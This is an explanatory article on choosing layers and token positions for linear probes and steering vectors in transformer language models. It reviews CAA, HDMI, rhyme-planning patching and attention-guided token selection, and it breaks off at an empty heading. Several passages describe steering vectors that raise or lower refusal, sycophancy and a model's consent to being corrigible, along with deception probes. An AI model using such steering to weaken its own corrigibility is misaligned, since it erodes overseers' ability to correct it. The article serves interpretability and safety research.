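# Which token positions to read and edit when probing and steering language models

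## What does it mean to read or edit a model at a token position?

Probing reads a language model's activations and steering edits them, both without changing the model's weights. Activations are the lists of numbers that the model computes between taking in a text and predicting how it continues. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on activations to predict a property of the text or of the model's behaviour, such as whether a statement is true. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to the activations while the model runs, to change what the model writes.

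A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, computes an activation vector for each token, or piece of text, at every layer. A prompt of a thousand tokens in a model with 32 layers yields 32,000 vectors, and to probe or steer the model, one has to pick some of them. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a study of probes for true and false statements, describes this as choosing two coordinates, a layer and a token position.

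### One prompt, seventeen positions

A token is the unit of text that a model processes. It can be a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a punctuation mark, or a control marker that the user never sees. Developers train chat models on conversations wrapped in a fixed template of control markers. The sample prompt in Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation, "What is the capital of France?", comes to 17 tokens with the template's markers but without the optional system message.

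| Position | Token |
|---|---|
| 1 | marker for the start of the text |
| 2 | marker that opens a role header |
| 3 | "user" |
| 4 | marker that closes a role header |
| 5 | double line break |
| 6 | "What" |
| 7 | "is" |
| 8 | "the" |
| 9 | "capital" |
| 10 | "of" |
| 11 | "France" |
| 12 | "?" |
| 13 | marker for the end of a turn |
| 14 | marker that opens a role header |
| 15 | "assistant" |
| 16 | marker that closes a role header |
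| 17 | double line break |

Positions 13 to 17 are the chat-template tokens that end the user's message and start the model's reply. These tokens are the same for every question. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, a Llama 3 prompt always ends with the last user message followed by the assistant header, so the last token the model processes before it replies is never part of the user's text. If the model answers "Paris.", the word is at position 18 and the full stop is at position 19.

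### The residual stream and causal attention

Each token enters the model as a vector, its embedding. Every layer then adds two things to that vector. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) draws the division of labour plainly: attention moves information between token positions, while the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Writing h(t, l) for the vector at position t after layer l, and leaving out normalisation,

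h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + attention(t, l) + MLP(t, l).

This running sum is the residual stream. The idea of the stream as a channel through which layers communicate goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result, which stays there unless a later layer removes it. This persistence also makes steering possible, because a vector that a researcher adds after layer 14 is part of the input to layer 15 and, through the sum, to every later layer.

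Attention is the only step that connects positions, and it works in one direction. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, simplified here, one attention head adds to position t the sum

Σ α(t, i) · h(i, l−1) · W, over all positions i ≤ t,

where W is a matrix of learned weights and the α(t, i) are attention weights that add up to 1. The condition i ≤ t makes the attention causal: h(t, l) depends on tokens 1 to t and on nothing later. In the example, the vector at position 9 ("capital") is exactly the same whether "of France" or "of Spain" follows, and no probe at that position can recover the country, however well someone trains it. At position 17 the whole prompt is available. Whether the particular fact a researcher wants is present there in a form that a linear probe can pick up is an empirical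 matter.

To predict a token, the model converts the last position's vector after the final layer into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The vector at position 17 therefore produces "Paris", and the one at position 18 produces the full stop.

Causal attention also lets inference software reuse earlier computation, which matters for steering. Attention computes a key for each position, which helps determine how much weight later positions give it, and a value, which is the content they receive. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) writes each as the residual stream vector h(i, l−1) multiplied by a learned matrix. Since that vector never changes when new tokens arrive, the software can compute the keys and values once and store them in the key-value cache. When "Paris" becomes position 18, the model runs its layers for only that position and reads the keys and values for the other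 seventeen from the cache.

An edit at one position can affect later positions through the cache. Suppose a researcher adds a vector at position 10 after layer 14. Positions 1 to 9 and the first fourteen layers stay the same. But the keys and values at position 10 change from layer 15 upward and stay in the cache, where every later token can attend to them. An edit confined to the prompt can therefore change the reply. The residual stream at a later position, such as 18, still starts from the embedding of its own token, so the vector does not appear there directly.

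### Probes, directions and AUROC

A linear probe turns an activation vector into a score:

s(t) = w · h(t, l) + b.

The direction w has as many entries as the residual stream, several thousand in a model with eight billion parameters, and b is a constant. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, adjusts w and b so that examples with the property score high and examples without it score low.

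A cruder method needs no training loop. Take the activations at the chosen positions, average them over the examples with the property to get μ₁, average them over the examples without it to get μ₀, and subtract:

v = μ₁ − μ₀.

This vector, the difference in means, can serve as a probe direction or a steering vector. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) used it as a probe under the name "mass-mean probing" and found it about as accurate as logistic regression on true and false statements, with more causal influence on the model's outputs. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) give a reason to steer with it: of all constant vectors that could be added to the negative examples' activations, it minimizes the mean squared distance to the activations of their positive partners. This theorem applies only to the positions where the activations were read, and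 experiments are needed to determine whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

A trained probe and a difference in means usually point in different directions, even when computed from the same data. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that, under textbook assumptions, the direction that best separates two classes is the difference in means multiplied by the inverse of the within-class covariance. This gives less weight to dimensions along which examples of the same class vary a lot, which helps a classifier and tilts the direction away from the line between the two class means.

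Researchers commonly grade probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two true statements score 3 and 1 and two false ones score 2 and 0. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes, but even a probe with an AUROC of 1 needs a sensible threshold before anyone can use it as an alarm. AUROC also requires one score per example, so a researcher who scores a text at many positions has to pool the scores first, for instance by averaging them. Different pooling rules can give the same probe different AUROCs.

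### The edit and its strength

Steering replaces the residual stream at one layer by a shifted copy:

h(t, l) ← h(t, l) + a · v, for every t in a chosen set E.

Here a is the steering strength, and a negative value steers in the opposite direction. The value of a is hard to interpret on its own because papers scale v differently. *Steering Awareness* (2025) leaves each vector at the length the subtraction produced. Sadeghi and Becker scale the direction to length 1 and then multiply it by the length of the activation it is added to, so a is a fraction of that activation's length. Working across models is hard without some correction like this. In their data, the average within-class variance per dimension was about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Google's Gemma-3-12B, so a raw strength that works on one would not suit the other.

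### Positions as sets

For a prompt of n tokens and a full text, reply included, of T tokens, these are the usual candidates.

| Name | Set of positions | In the example (n = 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Last token (k = 1) | {n} | {17} |
| Last k positions | {n−k+1, …, n} | {13, …, 17} for k = 5 |
| Whole prompt | {1, …, n} | {1, …, 17} |
| All generated tokens | {n+1, …, T} | {18, …, T} |
| Everything | {1, …, T} | {1, …, T} |

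The names for these sets of positions are ambiguous. "Last token" can mean the last word or punctuation mark of the user's message (position 12 in the example), the last token of the template (17), or the last token of a text that already includes an answer. In this template, the last k positions contain nothing the user wrote when k = 5, so k must be at least 6 to include the question mark.

Off-by-one errors can also occur in steering. Im and Li note that researchers often steer at all generated tokens. Taken literally, this leaves the first token of the reply unchanged, because the vector at position n, the last token of the prompt, produced it. Steering this way therefore has no effect on a test that measures only the first token of the answer. Sadeghi and Becker start steering at position n and continue from there.

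### Three choices within one method

A complete method can use up to three of these sets. A researcher fits w or v using activations from the read positions, runs the finished probe at the scoring positions, and edits activations at the edit positions, E. The mathematics does not require these sets to match.

In Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), all three differ. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) developed the method on Meta's Llama 2 Chat models and tested it on seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting correction or change). The method uses multiple-choice questions with two options. One corrigibility question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with A for yes and B for no. The researchers make two copies of each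 question, append the letter of the wanted answer to one and the unwanted letter to the other, and run both through the model. They save the residual stream vector at the letter's position in each copy, then subtract the unwanted copy's vector from the wanted one's. The steering vector is the average of these differences over the whole dataset, which has between 290 and 1,000 questions depending on the behaviour.

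The read set thus holds only the letter's position. The two copies are identical before the letter, and causal attention keeps later tokens from affecting earlier activations, so subtracting the activations at any earlier position gives zero. But reading at the letter also picks up which letter it is. Panickssery and colleagues found that the activations always separate by whether the letter is A or B, whatever the behaviour, and that they separate by behaviour only from about a third of the way up the layers. Averaging cancels the letter's own contribution to the extent that A and B are the wanted answer equally often.

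CAA makes its edit at different positions, adding the vector at every position after the end of the user's instruction. In free-form tests, those positions hold the reply. In the multiple-choice tests, a fixed opening, "My answer is (", follows the instruction, and CAA adds the vector at each token of that opening, just before the model picks a letter. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer to find the best one but used the same rule for positions throughout, and they suggested trying smaller, more targeted sets of positions in future work.

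The transfer from one position to many worked better for some behaviors than for others. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a strength of 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer on 50 held-out questions from 0.57 to 0.83, and a strength of −1 lowered it to 0.45. For sycophancy, the positive vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it. Free-form answers are a harder test because the vector has to act on ordinary sentences rather than a choice of letter. When GPT-4 graded the 7-billion-parameter model's free-form answers on a ten-point scale, corrigibility rose from 2.82 to 4.70, while refusal stayed at 4.62.

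Panickssery and colleagues also used the vectors as probes, scoring every token of a reply by its cosine similarity with the vector. In an answer that declined to help break into a friend's Instagram account, "I cannot help" scored positive on the refusal vector and the words describing the break-in scored negative. This was a coloured example with no AUROC, so it suggests that a direction taken from a single letter can pick out refusal in running text, but does not establish how accurately.

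Other methods combine the sets differently. *Steering Awareness* reads at the last token of a short prompt, "Tell me about" plus a concept, and adds the resulting vector only at the last prompt token. Sadeghi and Becker read and score at the last token of a labelled text, which is the end of an answer or a review because they use no chat template. Their edit begins at the last prompt token and, in the truthfulness tests, also covers the answer. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of deception probes, trains on the average over all response tokens except the final five. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) compares ways of reading in one experiment and places to edit in another.

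Turner and colleagues' Activation Addition (2023), the method that CAA builds on, took its vector from a single pair of prompts and added it at the first token position, whereas most later work looks at the end of the text. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) surveys how earlier methods choose read positions. It cites one work that aggregates over all tokens and seven that use a fixed token, either the last or the one before it.

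## Why do so many methods use the last token?

*Steering Awareness* uses the last prompt token and a layer about two-thirds of the way up the model. It justifies both choices only briefly, by citing earlier work on where steering has the most semantic influence. The architecture provides a stronger reason to use the last token. The model predicts each next token from the vector at the last position, which is also the only position whose vector depends on the whole text.

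### The direct path to the next token

Call the last position n and the number of layers L. After the final layer, the model turns the vector at position n into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary:

logits = U · h(n, L) + c.

U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token, and c is a constant. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Models usually normalise h(n, L) before multiplying it by U, but they do so separately at each position, so the argument stays the same.

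No other position appears in the formula, so the derivative of the logits with respect to h(t, L) is zero for every t < n. In the prompt about the capital of France, if a researcher added an enormous vector at "France" (position 11) after the final layer, the model would give "Paris" the same probability as before. Later tokens of the reply would not change either, because no attention layer comes after the edit to carry it to other positions.

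One layer lower, earlier positions gain some influence. Suppose a researcher adds a small vector d at position n after layer L−1. The running sum carries d into h(n, L) unchanged, and d also changes what the final layer's attention and MLP add to that sum. If the researcher adds d at position 11 instead, h(n, L−1) doesn't change. The edit can reach h(n, L) only through attention(n, L), where each head multiplies it by a learned matrix and by the attention weight α(n, 11). A head with a weight of 0.02 passes on a fiftieth of the transformed vector. The edit also changes the key at position 11, which can raise or lower that weight.

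The reasoning extends to every lower layer. Write J(m) for the derivative of what layer m adds at position n with respect to the vector it receives there. Attention never runs backwards, so an edit at the last position can only travel upward through that same position, and

∂h(n, L)/∂h(n, l) = (I + J(L)) · (I + J(L−1)) · … · (I + J(l+1)).

Multiplying this out gives the identity matrix I plus many terms that contain at least one J. The I term is the direct path, which carries an edit at the last position n to the top layer unchanged. An edit at an earlier position t has no such term, because every route from t to n includes at least one attention step. In a 32-layer model, eighteen layers remain for that step after an edit at layer 14, but only one remains after an edit at layer 31.

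The last position need not have the larger effect, though. The J terms can cancel part of the direct path, and a head can put nearly all of its weight on a single earlier token. Derivatives also describe small edits, whereas steering often uses large ones. *Steering Awareness* reports a small experiment with a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to report when someone had injected a vector. When the vector was injected at layer 28 of 42, the model detected 88% of injections at the first token, 93% at a middle token and 84% at the last. Attention in the remaining fourteen layers was enough to carry the signal from the earlier positions to the output. Detection by a model fine-tuned for it is different from ordinary steering, but the result shows that a vector can reach the output without being injected at the last token.

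### An intervention that follows the gradient

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, turn the formula for the logits into a method, Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI). It edits a single position, the one that predicts the next token, and by default a single layer, the last. Take a text that begins "The key". The model would continue with "is", and the researcher wants "are", as if the subject were plural. HDMI raises the margin

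m = logit("are") − logit("is").

At the final layer, the gradient of this margin is the row of U for "are" minus the row for "is", so finding it doesn't require training a probe. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, among all edits of a given length, one in this direction raises the margin the most. An edit chosen only to raise the logit of "are" can reduce the margin. If the row for "is" points the same way as the row for "are" and is longer, the edit raises the logit of "is" even more.

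The method takes 30 gradient steps of size 1. By the formula above, the gradient at the final layer is the same at every step and for every prompt, so the steps add up to a fixed steering vector equal to 30 times the difference between two rows of U.

The main test used Wikipedia sentences cut off just before a verb, and Khorasani and colleagues added suites of grammatical test sentences from a benchmark called CausalGym. They measured success with separate probes trained on unedited activations. Completeness is how closely the output of a probe for the subject's number matches the target value after the edit. Selectivity is how little the edit changes the output of a probe for an irrelevant property, such as the number of a nearby noun that is not the subject. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two. The three rival methods, AlterRep, PGD and FGSM, derive their edits from a trained probe.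 These are the scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Wikipedia sentences.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

On the much smaller Pythia-70M, HDMI reached a reliability of 0.89, and no other method exceeded 0.61. Dropping the "is" term from the margin cut completeness on Llama from 0.94 to 0.74 and left selectivity almost unchanged. But HDMI was less reliable than FGSM on one CausalGym suite, which tests long-distance dependencies between words, scoring 0.63 on Llama against FGSM's 0.96.

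Khorasani and colleagues computed these scores by applying probes to the edited vector, not by grading generated text. They also did not compare positions, which would have been uninformative at the final layer because an edit at any other position would not have affected the next token. The experiment shows that an edit at the predicting position can change one property while leaving another mostly unchanged, but it cannot show that the same position would be best at layer 14.

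### From the last token to the last k

The vectors just before the last one often depend on all the relevant text too. In the France prompt, positions 12 to 17 all depend on the complete question. The earlier of these positions don't depend on the template tokens that come after them, but those tokens are fixed and carry no information about the question. Any of the six positions could in principle hold whatever the model has computed about the question.

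The argument for reading the last k positions is that any of several neighbouring tokens could carry the decision, so a researcher who reads only one may miss it. The argument for editing several is similar. The neighbours have no direct path to the next token, but attention heads at position n and at every later position in the reply can read from them. If the model has copied its decision to several final tokens, an edit at one of them leaves the other copies in place. However, the positions are not interchangeable, because template tokens differ in what they carry. Edits at several positions also add up, so a strength that suits one position may be too strong for five.

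The argument also weakens as k grows. With k = 12, the set includes the token "What" at position 6, whose vector is identical for every question that starts with that word under the same template. Averaging that vector into a probe's input adds no information about the rest of the question.

### A reply has many last tokens

The last prompt token has a direct path only to the first generated token. Once the model has generated "Paris", position 18 becomes the last, and a vector added only at position 17 can affect the full stop only through the cache or by changing the word before it. This hardly matters when the answer is one word or one letter. It matters more for a behaviour such as the tone of a 300-token reply, where 299 of the tokens have no direct path from the last prompt token.

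Khorasani and colleagues ran into this limit when they extended HDMI to text editing. Their lookahead version changes the current vector so that a wanted word appears several tokens later, which requires carrying the gradient back through each predicted token. This can work over short distances. When asked to replace "was" with "were" in "Today, he was upset and left the room", the model wrote "we" instead of "he" and then "were". But when the edit was "his" to "her" in a sentence about a boy with a red shirt, the text still described a boy, because the gradient fades on its way back to words several tokens earlier. Khorasani and colleagues give only examples for these edits, not a success rate.

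*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) provides a measured comparison in its study of how models assign responsibility and blame. In one scenario, an artillery strike injures workers inside an abandoned building, and the model rates the blame of the general, the platoon leader or the soldier as no, low, medium or high. Theories of human blame point to five factors: whether the person acted intentionally, acted voluntarily, could foresee the outcome, could have prevented it and had a duty to prevent it. Yu and colleagues asked whether models represent these factors and whether the representations affect the verdict.

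Yu and colleagues prompted five open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to reason step by step before answering. Their first experiments used the position that predicts the answer label, after the reasoning. They chose it because the model there turns everything it has read and written into a judgement. They trained a logistic probe for each factor and layer, then removed whatever its direction shared with the other factors' probes. They scaled the remainder to length 1 and added it at that position alone, with a strength of 8. The model then produced a single token.

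Five models, five factors and two kinds of verdict gave 50 settings to test at each layer. A question passed only if pushing the factor up raised the verdict and pushing it down lowered it, wherever the four-point scale left room. A setting passed only if more than half of its questions did, with p < 0.01 in comparison with no edit, a random direction, and a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels. At 60% of the models' depth, 33 of the 50 settings passed, compared with six at 20% depth and nine at the final layer.

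The count can be low at the final layer even though an edit there feeds directly into the logits. The edit's effect on the logits for "high" and "low" depends on the rows of U for those words, and a direction that separates intentional from accidental acts need not resemble the difference between those rows. After an edit in the middle of the network, later layers can still convert that direction into one that does. HDMI avoids the problem by taking its direction from U.

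Yu and colleagues then moved both the probe and the edit back to the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Averaged over models, factors and layers, the probe's balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, where guessing scores 50%) was 73.8% at the last prompt token and 71.1% at the label-prediction step. Four of the five models did better at the earlier position. The exception was Qwen3-8B, where foresight, voluntariness and control were easier to read after the reasoning. The average difference is small, but it goes against the assumption that the latest position must hold the best summary because it has access to more text, including the model's own analysis.

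When Yu and colleagues let each model write its full reasoning after the edit and applied the same tests to the final label, the edit worked less well. Some settings still passed, mostly at intermediate layers and most often in the two Llama models, but the pattern was uneven across models, factors and layers. The path argument predicts roughly this result, because an edit at the last prompt token has a direct path to the first word of the reasoning, and the final label comes much later. However, the probes were new, so the direction changed as well as the distance, and a test that requires more than half of the questions to shift will miss a weaker effect. The experiment shows that the edit can still influence the label after full reasoning, but it doesn't isolate how much the distance weakens that influence.

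### Information at earlier positions

A single vector holds information about more than the next token, so reading one position can still reveal something about later ones. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) found this in GPT-J-6B, an older model with 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". The researchers transplanted the vector at "in" into the last position of an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model still produced "York" after "New". With a prompt optimised for this purpose, the model produced the correct second token more than 48% of the time, with the best results around the middle layers. Guessing from the preceding token alone was right 20% of the time. The test cases came only from places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so the 48% figure somewhat overstates accuracy on ordinary text.

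This finding partly supports the last-token convention, since the last prompt vector can contain information about the reply beyond its first token. But the vectors at every earlier position also contain information about tokens well ahead of them, and the model can retrieve it from those positions when needed, without first collecting it at the end of the prompt.

Rhyme lets researchers check which of the two happens. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," followed by a line break, and let them write the second line. The rhyming word comes about eight tokens after the line break. The line break is the last token before the model starts writing, so a researcher following the convention would look there.

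Probes seemed to support the convention. Ma and Rui trained them on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word the model would write. In the largest models of all three families tested, the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the largest gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. On ordinary text, probes predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than a guess from word frequencies, so the signal is specific to the rhyme. But in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, the gap was indistinguishable from zero, even though those models can use the same words at the line break.

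Ma and Rui then tested which position the models use, with a technique called activation patching. They ran a second version of each prompt with a different rhyme, such as "fear" in place of "fright", copied its vectors at one position into the original run, and counted how often the second line now rhymed with "fear". The rates below come from copying all layers at once, with five pairs of prompts and 20 samples for each.

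| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B is the exception among the 14 models tested. In the other 13, the rate at the line break never rose above 7%. The line break in those models may contain the rhyme, but the earlier word determines the second line, and the model can attend to that word at every step. This is compatible with the path argument, because the model writes the rhyming word from the position just before it, and attention brings the sound of "fright" directly to that position.

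In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves from the rhyme word to the line break. Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time and found that patching the rhyme word stops having much effect around layer 30 of 62, while patching the line break starts to work, with a peak rate of 63% at layer 33. They traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, one of which puts about 99% of its attention weight on the rhyme word. Patching only the route through these five heads gave a rate of 57%. The intervals are wide because the experiments used only five pairs of prompts. Nobody knows yet why this model differs from the others.

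Steering experiments with more data gave the same result. Ma and Rui computed difference-in-means vectors between ten rhyme sounds, using 100 prompts for each, and added them at one position with a strength of 1.5. In Gemma-3-27B, adding the vectors at the line break between layers 30 and 40 switched the rhyme in 85 to 95% of cases. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, adding them there had no effect at any layer, although the same method worked at the rhyme word.

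So a researcher who edited only the line break would have concluded that the rhyme can't be steered in two of these three models. Editing the last two or three positions would have avoided this mistake, because at most a comma separates the rhyme word from the line break. But k, the number of positions edited, would have to grow with every word after the line break. Ma and Rui's patching prompts include the first few words of the second line, such as "when suddenly they", and patching any position after the line break left the rhyme unchanged in all 14 models. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the comma also had almost no effect, although the rhyme word before it and the line break after it both matter.

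## Which of the final tokens should be read?

A chat prompt ends in several template tokens that, like the comma in the couplets, seem to carry no meaning, so "the last token" may refer to one of these or to the last token of the user's text. The last template token can also vary, because chat software usually treats the assistant header as optional. Without the header, the France prompt ends at the end-of-turn marker (position 13) instead of the line break (position 17).

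The same position counted back from the end can also hold different tokens in different models. In Llama 3, the second-to-last token is the marker that closes the role header. Qwen3's template has no such marker, so its second-to-last token is the word "assistant".

The template tokens can all attend to the complete question, but their vectors can still hold different information. Each position computes a query, which the model compares with the keys of earlier positions to set the attention weights. The query depends on the position's own token, so the marker that opens the header may draw on one part of the prompt and the line break on another.

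### Four tokens and 512 concepts

In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan measured how much this choice matters for steering Llama 3.1 8B. They used a benchmark of 512 concepts in five classes: fears, places that someone loves, personas, academic experts and moods.

For each concept, they asked the model for its thoughts on each of 400 statements, such as "Life is what you make of it". Half the prompts began with a prefix that induces the concept, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage", and the other half had no prefix. Every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which correspond to positions 14 to 17 in the France example.

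The researchers read one of these four tokens and fitted a vector at each layer with a recursive feature machine. This method trains a nonlinear predictor, finds the input directions that most affect its output, retrains with more weight on those directions, and keeps the strongest one. They then added the vectors at every token position in layers 2 to 32. Only the choice of which token to read varied, so the differences in the results come from that choice.

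For each concept, the steered model answered five questions, such as "What is the scariest thing in the world?", and GPT-4o marked whether each answer expressed the concept.

| Concept class | Opening header marker (14) | "assistant" (15) | Closing header marker (16) | Line break (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 9.3% | 10.3% | 12.1% |
| Loved places | 76.7% | 6.7% | 20.0% | 23.3% |
| Personas | 46.4% | 24.7% | 62.5% | 33.4% |
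| Experts | 36.3% | 13.5% | 54.7% | 33.9% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 78.8% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Average | 61.3% | 26.6% | 49.3% | 39.9% |

Each of these figures is the average share of the five questions that the model passed, although Davarmanesh and colleagues describe them as shares of concepts steered. A question counted as passed if any of six steering strengths worked, so the figures would probably be lower with a single strength fixed in advance.

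The last token, the line break, ranked third of four on average, and no token scored highest in every case. Reading at the opening marker instead of the closing one raised the score for fears from 10.3% to 74.5% but lowered it for moods from 99.0% to 72.5%. A researcher who tested only moods would have chosen the closing marker, then concluded from its low score on fears that they are nearly impossible to steer.

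The reversal appeared with difference in means, principal component analysis, linear regression and logistic regression, as well as with the recursive feature machine. With difference in means, the opening marker gave 72.5% for fears and the closing marker 5.9%, while for moods the opening marker gave 53.9% and the closing marker 97.1%. The ranking by average was less stable. It changed with linear regression, where the closing marker averaged 40.2% and the opening marker 34.2%. For experts, the opening marker gave 36.3% with the recursive feature machine and 9.2% with difference in means, so the best token also depends on the fitting method.

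These percentages come from one 8-billion-parameter model, so they justify comparing tokens in other models but not defaulting to the opening header marker.

### Choosing the token by its attention

The best token may also change from layer to layer. With four candidates in each of 32 layers there are 4³², or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, combinations, and testing just one of them on one concept takes 30 steered answers (five questions at six strengths). Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore choose the token without steering at all, by looking at how strongly each candidate attends to the prefix:

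1. Run the prompts that contain the prefix through the model and record the attention weights at every layer.
2. For each candidate token in each prompt, add up the weights it gives to the tokens of the prefix.
3. Keep each candidate's highest total over all the prompts.
4. At each layer, pick the candidate with the highest value and fit that layer's vector there.

In symbols, the token chosen at layer l is

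t(l) = argmax over t of [ max over prompts p of Σ α(t, j) ], summed over all positions j in the prefix,

where the weights α come from layer l and prompt p. Suppose the opening marker gives the prefix at most 0.30 of its attention at layer 12, and no other candidate gives it more than 0.10. The vector for layer 12 then comes from the opening marker, whatever the rule selects at layer 13.

This raised the average to 78.2%. Picking the best single token for each class with hindsight would have given 73.5%, so varying the token by layer improved on using one token per class. Nearly all of that improvement came from experts, where the rule scored 78.6% and the best single token scored 54.7%. For fears, the rule did slightly worse than the opening marker alone (72.7% against 74.5%).

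When the researchers averaged over prompts instead of taking the maximum in step 3, the overall score fell to 73.1%, mostly because the score for loved places dropped from 77.9% to 52.7%. The score for personas rose from 62.7% to 68.3%.

Attention to the prefix is a sensible guide to which final token to read because the candidate tokens are fixed, so the concept can reach them only through attention. But a candidate's attention weights on the prefix measure only the direct route. The concept may also reach a candidate through a token in the middle of the prompt, so a candidate could contain the concept while hardly attending to the prefix. A high weight also doesn't show what information the attention head copies.

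The attention totals can also serve as labels. Some prompts respond strongly to the prefix and others barely, so Davarmanesh and colleagues replaced the label 1 for every prefixed prompt with the chosen token's attention to the prefix. These graded labels raised the average on Llama 3.1 8B from 78.2% to 94.8%. The researchers tried ten steering strengths with the graded labels and six with the binary labels, but the binary labels still averaged about 78% when tried at the same ten. The benefit was less reliable in larger models. Graded labels raised the average from 74.7% to 83.0% on Llama 3.3 70B but lowered it from 83.0% to 72.5% on Llama 3.1 70B, where they caught up with the binary labels only after the researchers tripled the training data.

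The selection rule requires a prefix for the candidate tokens to attend to. Datasets of true and false statements, or of honest and deceptive replies, don't have one. To pick a token for such data, researchers have to compare the candidates on held-out examples. They can also average several final tokens, or learn a weight for each, instead of picking one.

### A correction from the line break to the last word

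In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) report finding that their code had been reading a template token. They were training probes on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to separate short-term from long-term choices. One question was what an organization should focus on, with "Firefighting and troubleshooting" as the short-term option and "Culture-building and capability development" as the long-term one. They joined the question to one of the options, wrapped the result in the chat template as a user message and read the token at index −1.

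That token was the line break after "assistant", which is the same in every prompt. To correct this, the researchers found the last end-of-turn marker and moved back one position, to the final token of the option.

| | Line break after "assistant" | Final token of the option |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the steering vector | 2.62 | 30.30 |
| Probe accuracy at the best layer | about 93% | 99.2% |

The probe result supports the correction. The researchers kept both options of a question on the same side of an 80/20 split, so a probe could not succeed by recognising a question from training. With 600 texts, the split leaves 120 for testing, so 99.2% accuracy means one error and 93% means about eight. The improvement is probably real, but its exact size depends on only a few texts.

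### What a larger norm does and does not show

Rios-Sialer and colleagues take the new vector's greater length as a sign of quality and describe the old one as essentially "normalized noise". The probe's 93% score shows that the activations at the line break did contain the distinction. The difference in means there could still be a noisy estimate of it, but the vector's norm alone isn't enough to determine whether it is.

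If the vector is a difference in means, its norm is the distance between the two class averages. Some distance arises by chance. With n examples per class, d dimensions and a typical within-class standard deviation of σ per dimension, two classes with no real difference would still have means about

σ · √(2d/n)

apart. For d = 2,560 and n = 300 this is about 4.1σ. A norm of 2.62 could therefore be pure chance if σ were 0.7, and would be well above chance if σ were 0.1. Recomputing the vector with shuffled labels gives this baseline without any assumption about σ.

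A longer vector also need not separate the classes better, because separation depends on the distance between the means relative to the spread around them. If every activation at one token were ten times as large as at another, the difference in means would be ten times as long and a probe would gain nothing. Under the textbook assumption of two normal distributions with the same covariance, the best linear classifier has an accuracy of

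Φ(Δ/2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Δ is the distance between the means in within-class standard deviations. An accuracy of 93% corresponds to a Δ of about 3.0, and 99.2% to about 4.8. By this rough calculation the separation grew by a factor of 1.6 while the norm grew by a factor of 11.6, so most of the increase in norm would reflect larger activations at the new token.

It is not entirely clear which vector the norm belongs to, because Rios-Sialer and colleagues define their steering vector as a difference in means in their glossary but build it from the probe's coefficients elsewhere. The length of a coefficient vector depends on the regularisation and on how the researcher scaled the inputs, so it is an even weaker guide.

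Rios-Sialer and colleagues scale the vector to length 1 before multiplying it by the steering strength, so its original norm doesn't affect steering. The correction could improve steering only by giving the vector a better direction. Their before-and-after comparison doesn't include a steering score for the old vector, so it doesn't show how much the correction helped steering.

Davarmanesh and colleagues tested the underlying idea more directly by choosing, at each layer, the token whose activations changed most in norm when they added the prefix. This worked less well than choosing by attention. They suggest this is because the prefix changes activations for reasons unrelated to the concept, for example by moving every later token to a higher position.

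A steering test that controls for vector length is more informative. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) expresses steering strength as a percentage of the average residual stream norm at the positions it edits. As a control, it also steers with vectors of the same length at right angles to the difference in means. If these shifted choices as much as the difference in means did, the effect would be due to vector length rather than direction.

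### The property being read

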